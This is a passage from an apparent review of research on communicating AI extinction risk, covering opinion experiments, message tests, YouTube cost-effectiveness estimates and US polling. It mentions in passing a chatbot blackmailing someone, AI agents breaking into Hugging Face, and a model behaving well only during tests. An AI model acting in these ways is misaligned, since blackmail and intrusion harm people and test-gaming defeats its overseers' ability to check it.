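Each scale spans four points, so a fall of 0.40 is a tenth of the possible range. Hou and colleagues calculate that the data on society are about 147,000 times as probable if opinions changed as they are if nothing changed. For safety testing, the figure is about 37. The first figure is very strong evidence that opinions changed, but it doesn't measure how much they changed.

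The last row shows that people agreed slightly less that humans might lose control after reading about dangerous AI. This is probably because the researchers asked different questions before and after. The first set included the mild statement that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included the claim that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off, which is much harder to agree with. Agreement fell in every group, but least among people who had read about severe risks, so the articles may have made loss of control more believable. Hou and colleagues compared this group only with its own earlier answers, and that comparison was inconclusive.

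The readers' expectations about AI replacing doctors, teachers and other workers hardly changed. This suggests that they responded to what the articles said rather than becoming gloomier about everything.

But most people encounter the subject under very different conditions from those in the experiment. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50, made them take a comprehension test after each article, and excluded those who scored below seven out of nine. Someone scrolling past a video has no such reason to pay attention. The experiment also can't show which of the three articles changed people's minds. A company's own report of a chatbot blackmailing someone might damage trust in safety testing more than any argument about extinction would. And the researchers never asked how likely readers thought extinction was, so we can't tell whether the articles changed that belief.

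### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 pause letter objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, such articles could do harm by making people more worried about catastrophe. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes to answer it, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A stronger version of the objection adds that technology companies benefit, because they would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than the faults of products they sell.

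*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into two steps. Talk about existential risk first has to cause effects such as more hype and investment, and these effects then have to distract people from present harms. The paper argues that the first step is doubtful because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. It also questions whether hype would necessarily distract from present harms. But it says some distraction is possible if people talk only about abstract future systems and explicitly play down what is happening now.

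Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the objection, that people who read about extinction become less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, one group about existential threats from AI, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in how dramatic they were.

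The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising their ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms didn't consistently fall. In the first experiment, readers of the existential headlines also rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms, perhaps because one alarming story about AI makes other bad news about it easier to believe.

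In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the evidence, but any distraction effect was too small or too unreliable to appear in both experiments.

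Participants thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They also rated the two about equal in impact if they happened. This is strange if taken literally, since human extinction would be far worse than a present harm such as job loss. Some people may have rated everything highly, or not pictured what the words meant. Either way, reading five headlines doesn't seem to be enough to make someone think seriously about extinction.

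Hoes and Gilardi let people rate each risk separately, so participants could worry about everything at once. Institutions can't always attend to everything at once. A newspaper has one front page, and a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, makes a similar point. It argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and government agendas. Gilardi's advice that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'", quoted in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, is sensible, but his experiments support it only for individual readers.

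Communicators who want to talk about extinction can therefore answer the simplest version of the objection. The version about companies and regulators requires different evidence, such as a record of how legislators spent their time before and after extinction became a political subject.

### The case for talking about nearer harms

Extinction stories may be a poor way to get people to act, even if they don't crowd out other worries. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns should start with harms people can easily imagine happening to them. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States. The themes were children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

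Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the respondent chose the most and least compelling, thinking about actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas many would call every message important on an ordinary scale.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. People aged 18 to 24 were slightly more receptive to it and ranked it fourth out of six. The theme mattered more than how a message presented it, although for jobs and children, direct statements of risk worked better than appeals to consensus or emotional stories.

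These results can help someone choose a single message for a leaflet. They don't show that the winning messages would get people to act, because respondents had to pick a winner from every set of four, even if none of the messages would have persuaded them to sign anything. For the same reason, a message that came last could still persuade many people. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public", but their test could only show that it was less appealing than the alternatives.

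Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled the whole theme down from about average. Better messages about extinction might also have raised that theme's score.

People in the focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain. If that is common, a campaign about jobs could lead many worried people to retrain rather than act politically. Messages about children may be more useful for a political campaign, since all three did consistently well and most people already think that governments should protect children.

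Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation. One of their coauthors is from Blue State, a campaign agency, and another from the Centre for Future Generations, a policy think tank. They know a lot about persuading people, but they also make or promote campaigns of the kind the paper recommends. The test is standard, and nothing suggests that they tampered with it. Still, they wrote the messages for every theme, including the one they expected to do badly, so a test by researchers with no preference would be more convincing.

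The paper gives three psychological reasons why extinction might be a bad subject: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives. These are plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects in messages about AI. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with affecting public opinion, even though nuclear war is an extinction-like threat too. They argue that the danger was not abstract to viewers, who had seen pictures of Hiroshima and, in many cases, lived through the Second World War.

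If they are right about this, the appeal of extinction messages should depend on recent events. The test took place nine months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so it would be worth repeating now that communicators can point to a real incident, even though nobody died in it.

### The case for talking about extinction directly

People who prefer to state the extinction claim plainly usually think the public hasn't heard it properly. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "there's this massive awareness gap with the public". On this view, it is too early to conclude that the message has failed. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the message has been prominent for three years without producing a mass movement. But people can see many headlines about AI doom without hearing why anyone believes the claim.

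A second reason is that waiting for people to become receptive may take too long. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of people on both sides of the debate, finds a version of this argument among six speakers. They argue that people don't feel the danger because there has been no catastrophe yet, and that researchers and institutions then deny the risk or censor themselves because it is unsettling. They add that humanity tends to respond only to an immediate crisis, so by the time the danger feels real, it will be too late to act. On this argument, communicators who avoid mentioning extinction because it tests badly would be adding to the silence that keeps people unreceptive.

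People who make this argument can explain away almost any disappointing result, because they can treat an audience that ignores the warning as further proof of complacency. They should be able to say what result would change their minds, such as people still ranking extinction last after hearing a full explanation.

The best reason for speaking plainly is probably that a campaign about jobs or children will tend to win measures about jobs or children, which might do nothing to prevent loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, leads to safety tests before release, independent audits and clear liability rules, all of which could later help with catastrophic risks. But they say this won't happen automatically, and that campaigns might end with only parental controls or age limits. Even a good safety test for a chatbot that talks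 to teenagers probably wouldn't detect a model that behaves well only during tests.

Gretta Duleba made the related argument in MIRI's communications strategy that a softened message can't justify a demand as large as a worldwide shutdown. So the two sides are partly answering different questions, since what gets people to sign a petition may not get them to support a specific, very costly policy. An experiment could test this by showing people either a jobs message or an extinction message, then asking everyone whether they support the same measure, such as an international limit on training powerful AI. If the jobs message produced more support there too, the case for extinction messages would be much weaker.

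A communicator may not have to choose between present problems and catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends using both in a fixed order. In July and August 2026, conservative and liberal men and women gave their moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI risk. The story that worked with all of them began with present problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then moved to the break-in at Hugging Face, and finally to catastrophe.

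This order seems sensible because each step gives the listener a reason to believe the next, and it fits the idea that people need something concrete. But the evidence comes from focus groups, which are better at finding sentences that put people off than at estimating how the public would react. Testing whether the order matters would require playing the same material in a different order to similar groups. Many people will also hear only the beginning, and a viewer who leaves a video after twenty seconds will have heard only that AI threatens jobs, which they probably already knew.

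### How long effects last

None of these studies shows whether people still held their new opinions a month later. The closest evidence comes from research on conversations about politics, mostly with AI systems instead of people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), adults in the United Kingdom talked for nine minutes on average to an AI that tried to persuade them on a political issue. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the rise of 6.4 percentage points after the Harvard talk faded at the same rate, it would have shrunk to about 2.5 points by April. This is only a rough guide, because a public lecture on extinction differs from a private conversation in many ways.

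Persuasive effects fade over longer periods, especially when the persuader is human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders and followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months later. The effect of talking to the AI had shrunk a lot but was still detectable, while the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable.

This matters most for the theory of change that relies on public pressure. If changes in opinion fade within months, one successful video does little for a vote the following year, and campaigns have to keep repeating their message. But recruitment can work if only a few people change a great deal. Even if the average effect is almost zero, one person in a thousand could go on to read everything available and then change careers. Such a rare effect would be hard to detect in experiments with a few thousand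 participants, so they provide little evidence about whether recruitment works.

### Whether people do anything

Communicators want people to write to a politician or apply for a job, but most experiments measure only what people say they think or would do. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development among their outcomes, but their article reports only how people rated AI's risks and benefits. A newer preregistered trial by Social Change Lab, which *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* recommends to people in AI safety, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to consider different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Willingness is closer to the goal than opinion is, though saying you would act takes little effort.

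In a climate experiment, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual report or an AI-written letter from the future. For some parents, the letter was written as if by their own child as an adult. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity. This is a reason to doubt that messages about children will turn concern about AI into action, although climate change is a much more familiar subject, on which many parents had presumably made up their minds.

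*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on political behaviour. It also cites research in other fields where changes in attitudes didn't reliably predict changes in behaviour. So a communicator who wants signatures should count them, even if surveying attitudes is easier.

Even real actions may not lead to further ones. One part of the study of expert persuaders compared an AI with professional fundraisers from a British firm that had seven years of experience raising money for Save the Children. When the researchers offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on their decision.

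### Who should deliver the message

None of the four main studies of AI risk messages tested whether people trust a scientist more than a campaigner, or a favourite creator more than either. The letters from the future had different supposed authors, and a letter from the reader's own child was no better at raising donations than one from a stranger. We can't infer much from this about real people whom an audience has followed for years.

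The evidence about the form of a message is better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same AI, depending on the model. One reason may be that an AI in conversation can respond to a person's own objection, while a fixed message can only address objections predicted in advance. If this also holds for people, talking to a colleague could change their mind more than sending them an article, though an article can reach thousands of readers.

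Vael Gates's follow-up with AI researchers is still the only direct evidence on human conversations about AI risk. The lasting effects they reported are far better than the trials of political persuasion would suggest, but AI researchers have more reason than most people to keep thinking about the subject afterwards.

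## How much attention does a dollar buy, and is attention the right measure?

A persuasive message can still be a waste of money if hardly anyone sees it. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025) tried to estimate how much attention YouTube channels about AI risk get per dollar spent. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that publishes its calculations so that donors can check them and change the assumptions. Abramovitch complained that AI safety funders rarely do anything similar. He started with YouTube because view counts are public, while the results of policy work are mostly hidden.

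Both men had a stake in the answer. Chen works at Manifund, a platform through which donors fund projects, and Abramovitch gives out grants through it. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, the newsletter version of their estimate, mentions that videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that Manifund might run a fellowship for creators. But Chen and Abramovitch published their spreadsheet and asked for corrections, and they soon received many.

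### How the estimate works

The basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of one person's watching time. If 1,000 people start a 12-minute video and watch a third of it on average, the video gets 4,000 viewer-minutes. When creators sent their own figures, Abramovitch used those. Otherwise he took views and video lengths from YouTube and usually assumed that people watch 33% of a video.

He then multiplied by three weights to get quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVMs), and divided by the cost:

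QAVM per dollar = views × video length × share watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × message weight ÷ cost

| Weight | What it measures | What a weight of 1 means | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | How much influence, money or promise the viewers have | A person picked at random from the whole world | Normally 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 |
| Fidelity | How well the video gets its message across, and how important that message is | The average AI safety video by Robert Miles | Normally 0.01 to 10 |
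| Message | How closely the message matches what the evaluator wants viewers to hear | A perfect match | −1 to 1 |

An audience of only the US president might get a weight of a billion. If you would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of a Miles video, its fidelity weight is 0.25. Someone who most wants viewers to change careers might give a message weight of 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI, and −1 to one that calls for AI to go as fast as possible.

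Fidelity normally means how accurately an idea is passed from one person to another, but here it also includes how much the idea matters. The message weight largely measures that too, so an evaluator who dislikes a video's message can mark it down twice.

The weights can easily matter more than the data. Within the normal ranges, the product of the audience and fidelity weights can range from 0.001 to 1,000. By comparison, when the commenter Michael Dickens ranked ten of the channels by unweighted views per dollar, the best got about 200 times as many as the worst. Abramovitch expected disagreement about the weights and encouraged readers to use their own.

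### What the channels cost

Abramovitch counted creators' time at its market rate even if nobody paid them for it, and subtracted what they earned from advertising and sponsors.

| Channel | Cost | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | $126,000 | One video: $50,750 in spending and about $75,200 in staff time |
| AI Species (Drew Spartz) | $200,000 | $100,000 in spending and about a year of his time |
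| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000, less $500,000 in revenue | Two years of a podcast |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | A guess of $100,000 a year for ten years |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | The channel's own total |

Costs were hard to estimate from outside. For Rational Animations, Abramovitch added up the grants he could find and allowed 10% for other donors, which came to about $3.5 million. The channel then told him the total was $4,395,132. He says it spent more than all the other channels combined, which is the main reason it came only eighth in his ranking despite having the most views.

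Subtracting revenue makes sense for a donor who wants to know how much a channel needs from donors, but it produces odd scores. It reduces the cost of Cognitive Revolution from $750,000 to $250,000, which triples the podcast's score even though people watch it for the same amount of time. A channel that broke even would have an infinite score, and a profitable one would have a negative score. Abramovitch admitted that this "somewhat breaks" his formulas. Cognitive Revolution was one of the two channels he rated highest, and it might not need a donation.

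### Robert Miles's score

Miles's videos set the standard for fidelity, so their fidelity weight is 1 by definition. Abramovitch estimated that the channel had 31.6 million viewer-minutes and cost $1 million, or 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar. He gave Miles an audience weight of 12. The message weight seems to have been 1 too, since a critic who compared the totals treated Miles's combined weight as 12. The score is then 31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1, or about 379 QAVM per dollar. With the audience weight of 4 that Abramovitch gave Rational Animations, it would be about 126.

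Miles had missed Abramovitch's messages and replied after publication. His channel's actual watch time was 46.4 million minutes, and he thought his grants totaled only about $300,000. Abramovitch's estimate also left out Miles's videos on Computerphile, the channel where he started, which he estimated had been watched for another 97 million minutes. He concluded that Abramovitch had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8.

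| Viewer-minutes | Cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar, audience weight 12 | QAVM per dollar, audience weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million (first estimate) | $1 million | 32 | 379 | 126 |
| 46.4 million (actual, own channel) | $1 million | 46 | 557 | 186 |
| 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 | 1,856 | 619 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 | 1,916 |

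The highest score is 45 times the lowest, for the same person and mostly the same videos. I would trust the second row most. Chen replied that the $1 million included the income Miles gave up by making videos, which is a real cost even though no funder paid it. Computerphile also had its own costs and had built its own audience, so dividing those minutes by Miles's grants alone understates their cost.

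The audience weight has a weaker basis. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of him. But only four of the 50 were people Abramovitch had contacted because they worked in the field. He met the others at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday. Michael Trazzi, a creator who later joined the first Frame group, objected that this shows promising people watch Miles, which doesn't mean his viewers are generally promising. If all 500 AI safety researchers in a city had seen his videos, along with 500,000 other people, every researcher would name him, but only about one viewer in a thousand would be a researcher.

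Another of Abramovitch's reasons was that many of Miles's viewers came from Computerphile, which attracts young people interested in science and computing. He also pointed out that the average American income is about seven times the world average. If income is a rough guide to influence, even ordinary American viewers would get a weight of 7. By that standard, 12 is not excessive for Miles, but 4 looks low for Rational Animations.

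### Comparing channels with advertising

Abramovitch and Chen conclude that good channels produce about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. To show that this is a lot, they calculate the cost of buying attention directly. Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for a view of roughly 15 seconds, or about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement costs $8 million and reaches 120 million Americans, which is also about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar.

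The 300 for channels includes weights for quality and the 8 for advertising does not, so their ratio of nearly forty is not a fair comparison. On the first estimate, Miles's channel got 31.6 unweighted minutes per dollar, about four times what an advertiser would get. The rest of his apparent advantage comes from the audience weight. Abramovitch and Chen suggest a weight of 3 for the Super Bowl's audience, which raises the 8 to 24 QAVM per dollar.

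Even 24 isn't quite comparable, because it makes advertising look better than it should. It leaves out the cost of making the advertisement, assumes that a minute of it is as good as a minute of Miles's videos, and doesn't account for the fact that people who see an advertisement haven't chosen to watch it. But an advertiser can buy more minutes tomorrow at about the same price, while nobody can simply buy another successful channel.

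Abramovitch and Chen also translate 150 to 300 QAVM as 2.5 to 5 hours, but those hours are not actual viewing time. With Miles's weights, 300 QAVM is 25 minutes of watching.

Abramovitch wrote that the estimate shouldn't cause large changes in funding. But when Mox advertised a three-month fellowship for twenty creators, it cited about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as "remarkable efficiency" and called the field an opportunity for "attention arbitrage". An average over channels that had already found an audience is weak evidence of what twenty new creators would achieve.

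### The dispute over Trazzi's TikTok account

Trazzi had a personal reason to check the numbers closely, since they covered his own TikTok account, where he was posting clips from interviews. The published estimate gave the account 18 viewer-minutes per dollar, while he calculated 389. He called both figures quality-adjusted, but they only make sense as unweighted minutes. Abramovitch had given the account a combined weight of 0.1. With that weight and the $8,000 cost that Trazzi reported, 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar would require 31 million minutes of watch time, but he later reported 4.15 million.

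Part of the disagreement was about those minutes. TikTok doesn't make total watch time easy to find, so when Abramovitch asked for it, Trazzi sent him view counts instead. Abramovitch multiplied these by an average video length and an assumed share watched, and got a result about ten times too low.

The other part was about unpaid time. Trazzi counted only the four weeks he had worked on a grant, at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch replied that Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks, so the cost should be $26,000, slightly more than the $24,000 Abramovitch had published. He had treated other creators the same way, and said that otherwise people could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. Creators who work for free usually ask for funding later, and they could be doing something else in the meantime.

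Abramovitch was right about this, and Trazzi told him he could use $26,000, but Trazzi was right about the minutes. With both corrections, the account gets 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, about nine times the published figure and twenty times what an advertiser would get.

Even if everyone agrees on the time and the money, the score still depends on the weights. Trazzi proposed an audience weight of 3, because most of his viewers were over 35 and more than half lived in rich countries. He first set fidelity at 0.9. Another commenter objected that people on TikTok scroll idly and don't engage properly, and Trazzi later agreed that 0.9 was far too high and halved it. With a message weight of 0.75, his combined weight is about 1, ten times Abramovitch's. The account therefore scores 160 QAVM per dollar with Trazzi's weights and 16 with Abramovitch's.

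Trazzi found a larger error in the figures for the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Abramovitch had credited it with 17 million views, but that was the total for the institute's whole YouTube channel, and about 12 million of those views came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast episodes had about 1 million. Trazzi also thought 33% was much too high for the share of a long interview that people watch, since viewers watched an average of only 12% of his own most popular podcasts.

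Chen was more confident in the ranking of the channels than in the value of one QAVM. Parts of the ranking seem fairly robust. Dickens recalculated it in several ways, and AI in Context and AI Species were in the top three each time. But Trazzi's TikTok account ranged from fifth to first depending on the method, so the estimate can't show whether short videos are better than long ones.

### What the next dollar buys

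Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured average cost-effectiveness, while a donor needs to know what an additional dollar would achieve. The two can differ greatly. Miles's early videos will keep getting views whether or not anyone funds him next year, and doubling his budget wouldn't necessarily double the number of good videos he makes.

AI in Context, 80,000 Hours' channel, shows how unreliable a good average can be. When Abramovitch and Chen published their estimate, the channel's score came from a single hit, its video about the *AI 2027* scenario. One of the channel's staff warned readers in the comments to expect the next video to do worse. In December 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* reported how that video did.

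| Video | Views | Hours watched | Cost per hour watched | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | 8.9 million | 1.4 million | $0.11 | 545 |
| *If you remember one AI disaster, make it this one* | 2.7 million | 419,000 | $0.39 | 154 |

The second video was still a great success, but each dollar bought less than a third as much attention as it had with the first. Someone deciding whether to fund the first video would have had only 80,000 Hours' forecast to go on, which was for just 15,000 to 50,000 views. The cost per hour implies that 80,000 Hours spent about $154,000 on that video, a little more than it had told Abramovitch. If the video had got 50,000 views of the same average length, each dollar would have bought three minutes of attention, and YouTube advertising would have been the better deal.

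The estimate also leaves out failures. One commenter pointed out that judging whether to fund creators requires counting the channels that collapsed or never found an audience. Including them would lower the average, perhaps by a lot. But the host of Doom Debates, the channel that came last in Dickens's rankings, argued that counting only past views penalises young channels that may grow quickly. Abramovitch answered that every creator could claim future growth, and that funders should make small grants and then expand what works. That seems the right policy, although a ranking of established channels doesn't help much with choosing the small grants.

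In an earlier post about its videos, 80,000 Hours estimated that each additional hour of engagement cost about 100 times less when it promoted videos to new audiences than when it promoted written articles. But the charity's later disappointment with its advertising showed that a low cost per hour was not enough.

### Are all minutes worth the same?

In the formula, someone's hundredth minute with a subject counts as much as their first, though Dickens suspected that it matters far less. Trazzi's TikTok account came first when the channels were ranked by views per dollar instead of minutes, with 217 views per dollar to the next channel's 36.

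Another commenter said they would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but said he would prefer the long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. The short video would get 200 million viewer-minutes and the long one 300 to 360 million, so he apparently values a minute of a long video at somewhat more than half a minute of a short one. He thought the two values were close enough to equal for a first attempt. He also asked when anyone had last acted because of a video of a minute or less.

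Spartz supported him with evidence from advertisers, who have a financial reason to find out which viewers respond. He said a view of a short video is worth 10 to 100 times less to them than a view of a long one. But even among long videos, value doesn't rise in proportion to length. Spartz earned about $7 per thousand views from a 40-minute video and $4 from a 10-minute one. Advertising prices also depend on who buys things, so a retired couple choosing a cruise may be worth more to an advertiser than a student choosing a career.

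### From watching to learning and acting

Martin Percy, who makes interactive videos, objected that YouTube measures exposure and provides no data on whether viewers understood anything or changed their minds. He thought an honest title for the estimate would mention only the cost per view. His alternative is to ask people questions during a video. In his workshops on AI, the share of participants who thought the AI revolution was as important as the evolution of humans rose from about 10% at the start to 40% at the end. Participants may have wanted to please the presenter, which is also a problem with the Harvard survey, but he did at least measure what they believed.

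The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works mainly through newspapers, combined the two approaches. The group surveyed people exposed to its articles and found that, on average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and kept the new view. It then estimated that it had persuaded about 1.8 million people and calculated 254 unweighted minutes of reading per dollar. The founder conceded that the audience figures, which came mostly from newspaper circulation, may be too high. Many people who buy a newspaper never open the article's page, so the 1.8 million estimate is much less reliable than the survey.

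Learning may not lead to action either. One commenter compared counting QAVMs to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. If anything, the comparison is too generous to QAVMs, because researchers have used trials to estimate how many lives bednets save, so a charity can estimate lives saved from nets handed out. Nobody has a similar figure for how many viewer-minutes it takes to produce a letter to a politician or a new researcher.

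Mox credits Miles with inspiring dozens of career changes. If that means 24, each one took about 1.3 million viewer-minutes and cost $42,000 on Abramovitch's original figures. If 60% of those people would have entered the field anyway, the cost per additional person is about $104,000. That could still be good value for someone who spends decades on useful research. But this is a rough guess that depends on what "dozens" means and on a 60% figure we made up, and a more precise count of viewer-minutes wouldn't improve it.

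We can sometimes count the simpler actions that a video leads to. The creator Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to email their representatives about AI. According to Trazzi, about 80,000 views led to 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that got far more views but led to fewer emails. Trazzi thought this was because Siliconversations talked about sending emails throughout, instead of discussing AI risk and leaving a link underneath. Ranking the two by viewer-minutes would probably have favored the Rational Animations video, even though it led to fewer emails.

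Emails also have weaknesses as a measure. A few enthusiasts may send several each, and a legislator's office may ignore a hundred identical ones. If funders paid per email, creators would also make more videos about sending emails and fewer that help someone understand the subject well enough to work on it.

### Other ways to measure success

Lucia, another commenter, proposed tracking each step from money to a finished video, then to reach, engagement, and changes in knowledge and behaviour. She suggested counting shares, comments, clicks through to career advice, and offers of help to creators. Some of these are easy to collect. Clicks are probably the most useful, because an organisation such as 80,000 Hours could check how many visitors from a given video later apply for advice or a job.

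Dickens suggested separating new viewers from old ones. If a channel usually gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, most of the extra 90,000 presumably come from new viewers, so a funder could give those views more weight. This would help when the goal is recruitment or public awareness, because repeatedly reaching the same enthusiasts does little for either.

For recruitment, the best unit may be research itself. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures the benefits of a prize, a social event and a workshop in quality-adjusted research years. A funder could in principle use the same unit for a video by estimating how many viewers go into research, how good they are at it and how long they stay. Most of these numbers would be guesses, but they would at least be about the result the funder wants. The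 unit wouldn't include the value of persuading a legislator, so it can't replace the other units.

An economics student at the University of California, Berkeley, has applied on Manifund for $14,800 to test QAVMs directly. The student would hold eight watch parties with ten people each, and record how well they understood videos about AI safety and how curious they were afterwards. Trained raters would score transcripts and comments for about 50 videos, and four experts would check the scoring rules. Comparing the results with YouTube's statistics might show whether any statistic predicts understanding. Eighty people who agree to attend a watch party in Berkeley are an unusual audience, and the plan doesn't include a control group. But the study would cost only about an eighth as much as the first AI in Context video.

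## Has public communication changed opinion and politics?

Even a perfect count of viewer-minutes wouldn't show whether a country changed its mind about AI risk or whether its politicians acted on it. People's opinions, how high they rank the issue among their concerns (its salience) and what legislators do can each change without the others. In the United States, where most of the polling took place, opinion changed less between 2023 and 2026 than the headlines suggest. Salience rose quickly in 2026 from a low level, and legislators responded mostly with meetings, hearings and bills.

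### What people think

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare because most surveys capture a single moment. The polling company YouGov has one of the longer series. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The same question appears in YouGov (2023), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), and MarketingProfs, a trade site, cites another result from late 2024.

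| When YouGov asked | People | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not stated | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern was about as high in the spring of 2026 as three years earlier, with a dip in between. The first poll came days after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME, so the series has no reading from before the field went public. The smaller polls have a margin of error of about four points each, which means that two of them need to differ by five or six points before the gap means much. The fall after 2023 passes that test and the rise in early 2025 just about does, but the last step, from 43% to 45%, doesn't. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out during that last step. A bestseller evidently didn't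 move the country enough for a poll of this size to notice. (Concern might have fallen again without it, which the series can't rule out.)

By September 2026, opinion on AI risk had divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Another poll that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

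Other polls from 2026 have much higher numbers, but they don't form a single series with older results. The usual baseline is the July 2023 poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, in which YouGov found that 70% of 1,001 voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Four months later, only 43% of adults told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. This 27-point gap is larger than any change in the table, and most of it probably comes from the wording, since it is easier to agree that somebody should deal with a risk than to worry about it.

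The questions in the autumn of 2026 were also fairly easy to agree with. A Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted by the research firm Public First on 13–15 September, offered several levels of risk. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, or 63% in all. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. David Shor, who leads the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, reported that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival", which even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably say.

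So it is safe to say that a majority of Americans now see AI as a possible threat to humanity. How much that majority grew in 2026 is much less certain, because none of these three questions has a published equivalent from 2023. Quinnipiac did repeat a question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March, even though much had happened in between.

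In the same poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. This is relevant to communicators who concentrate on loss of control, because much of the concern in these polls may be about something else.

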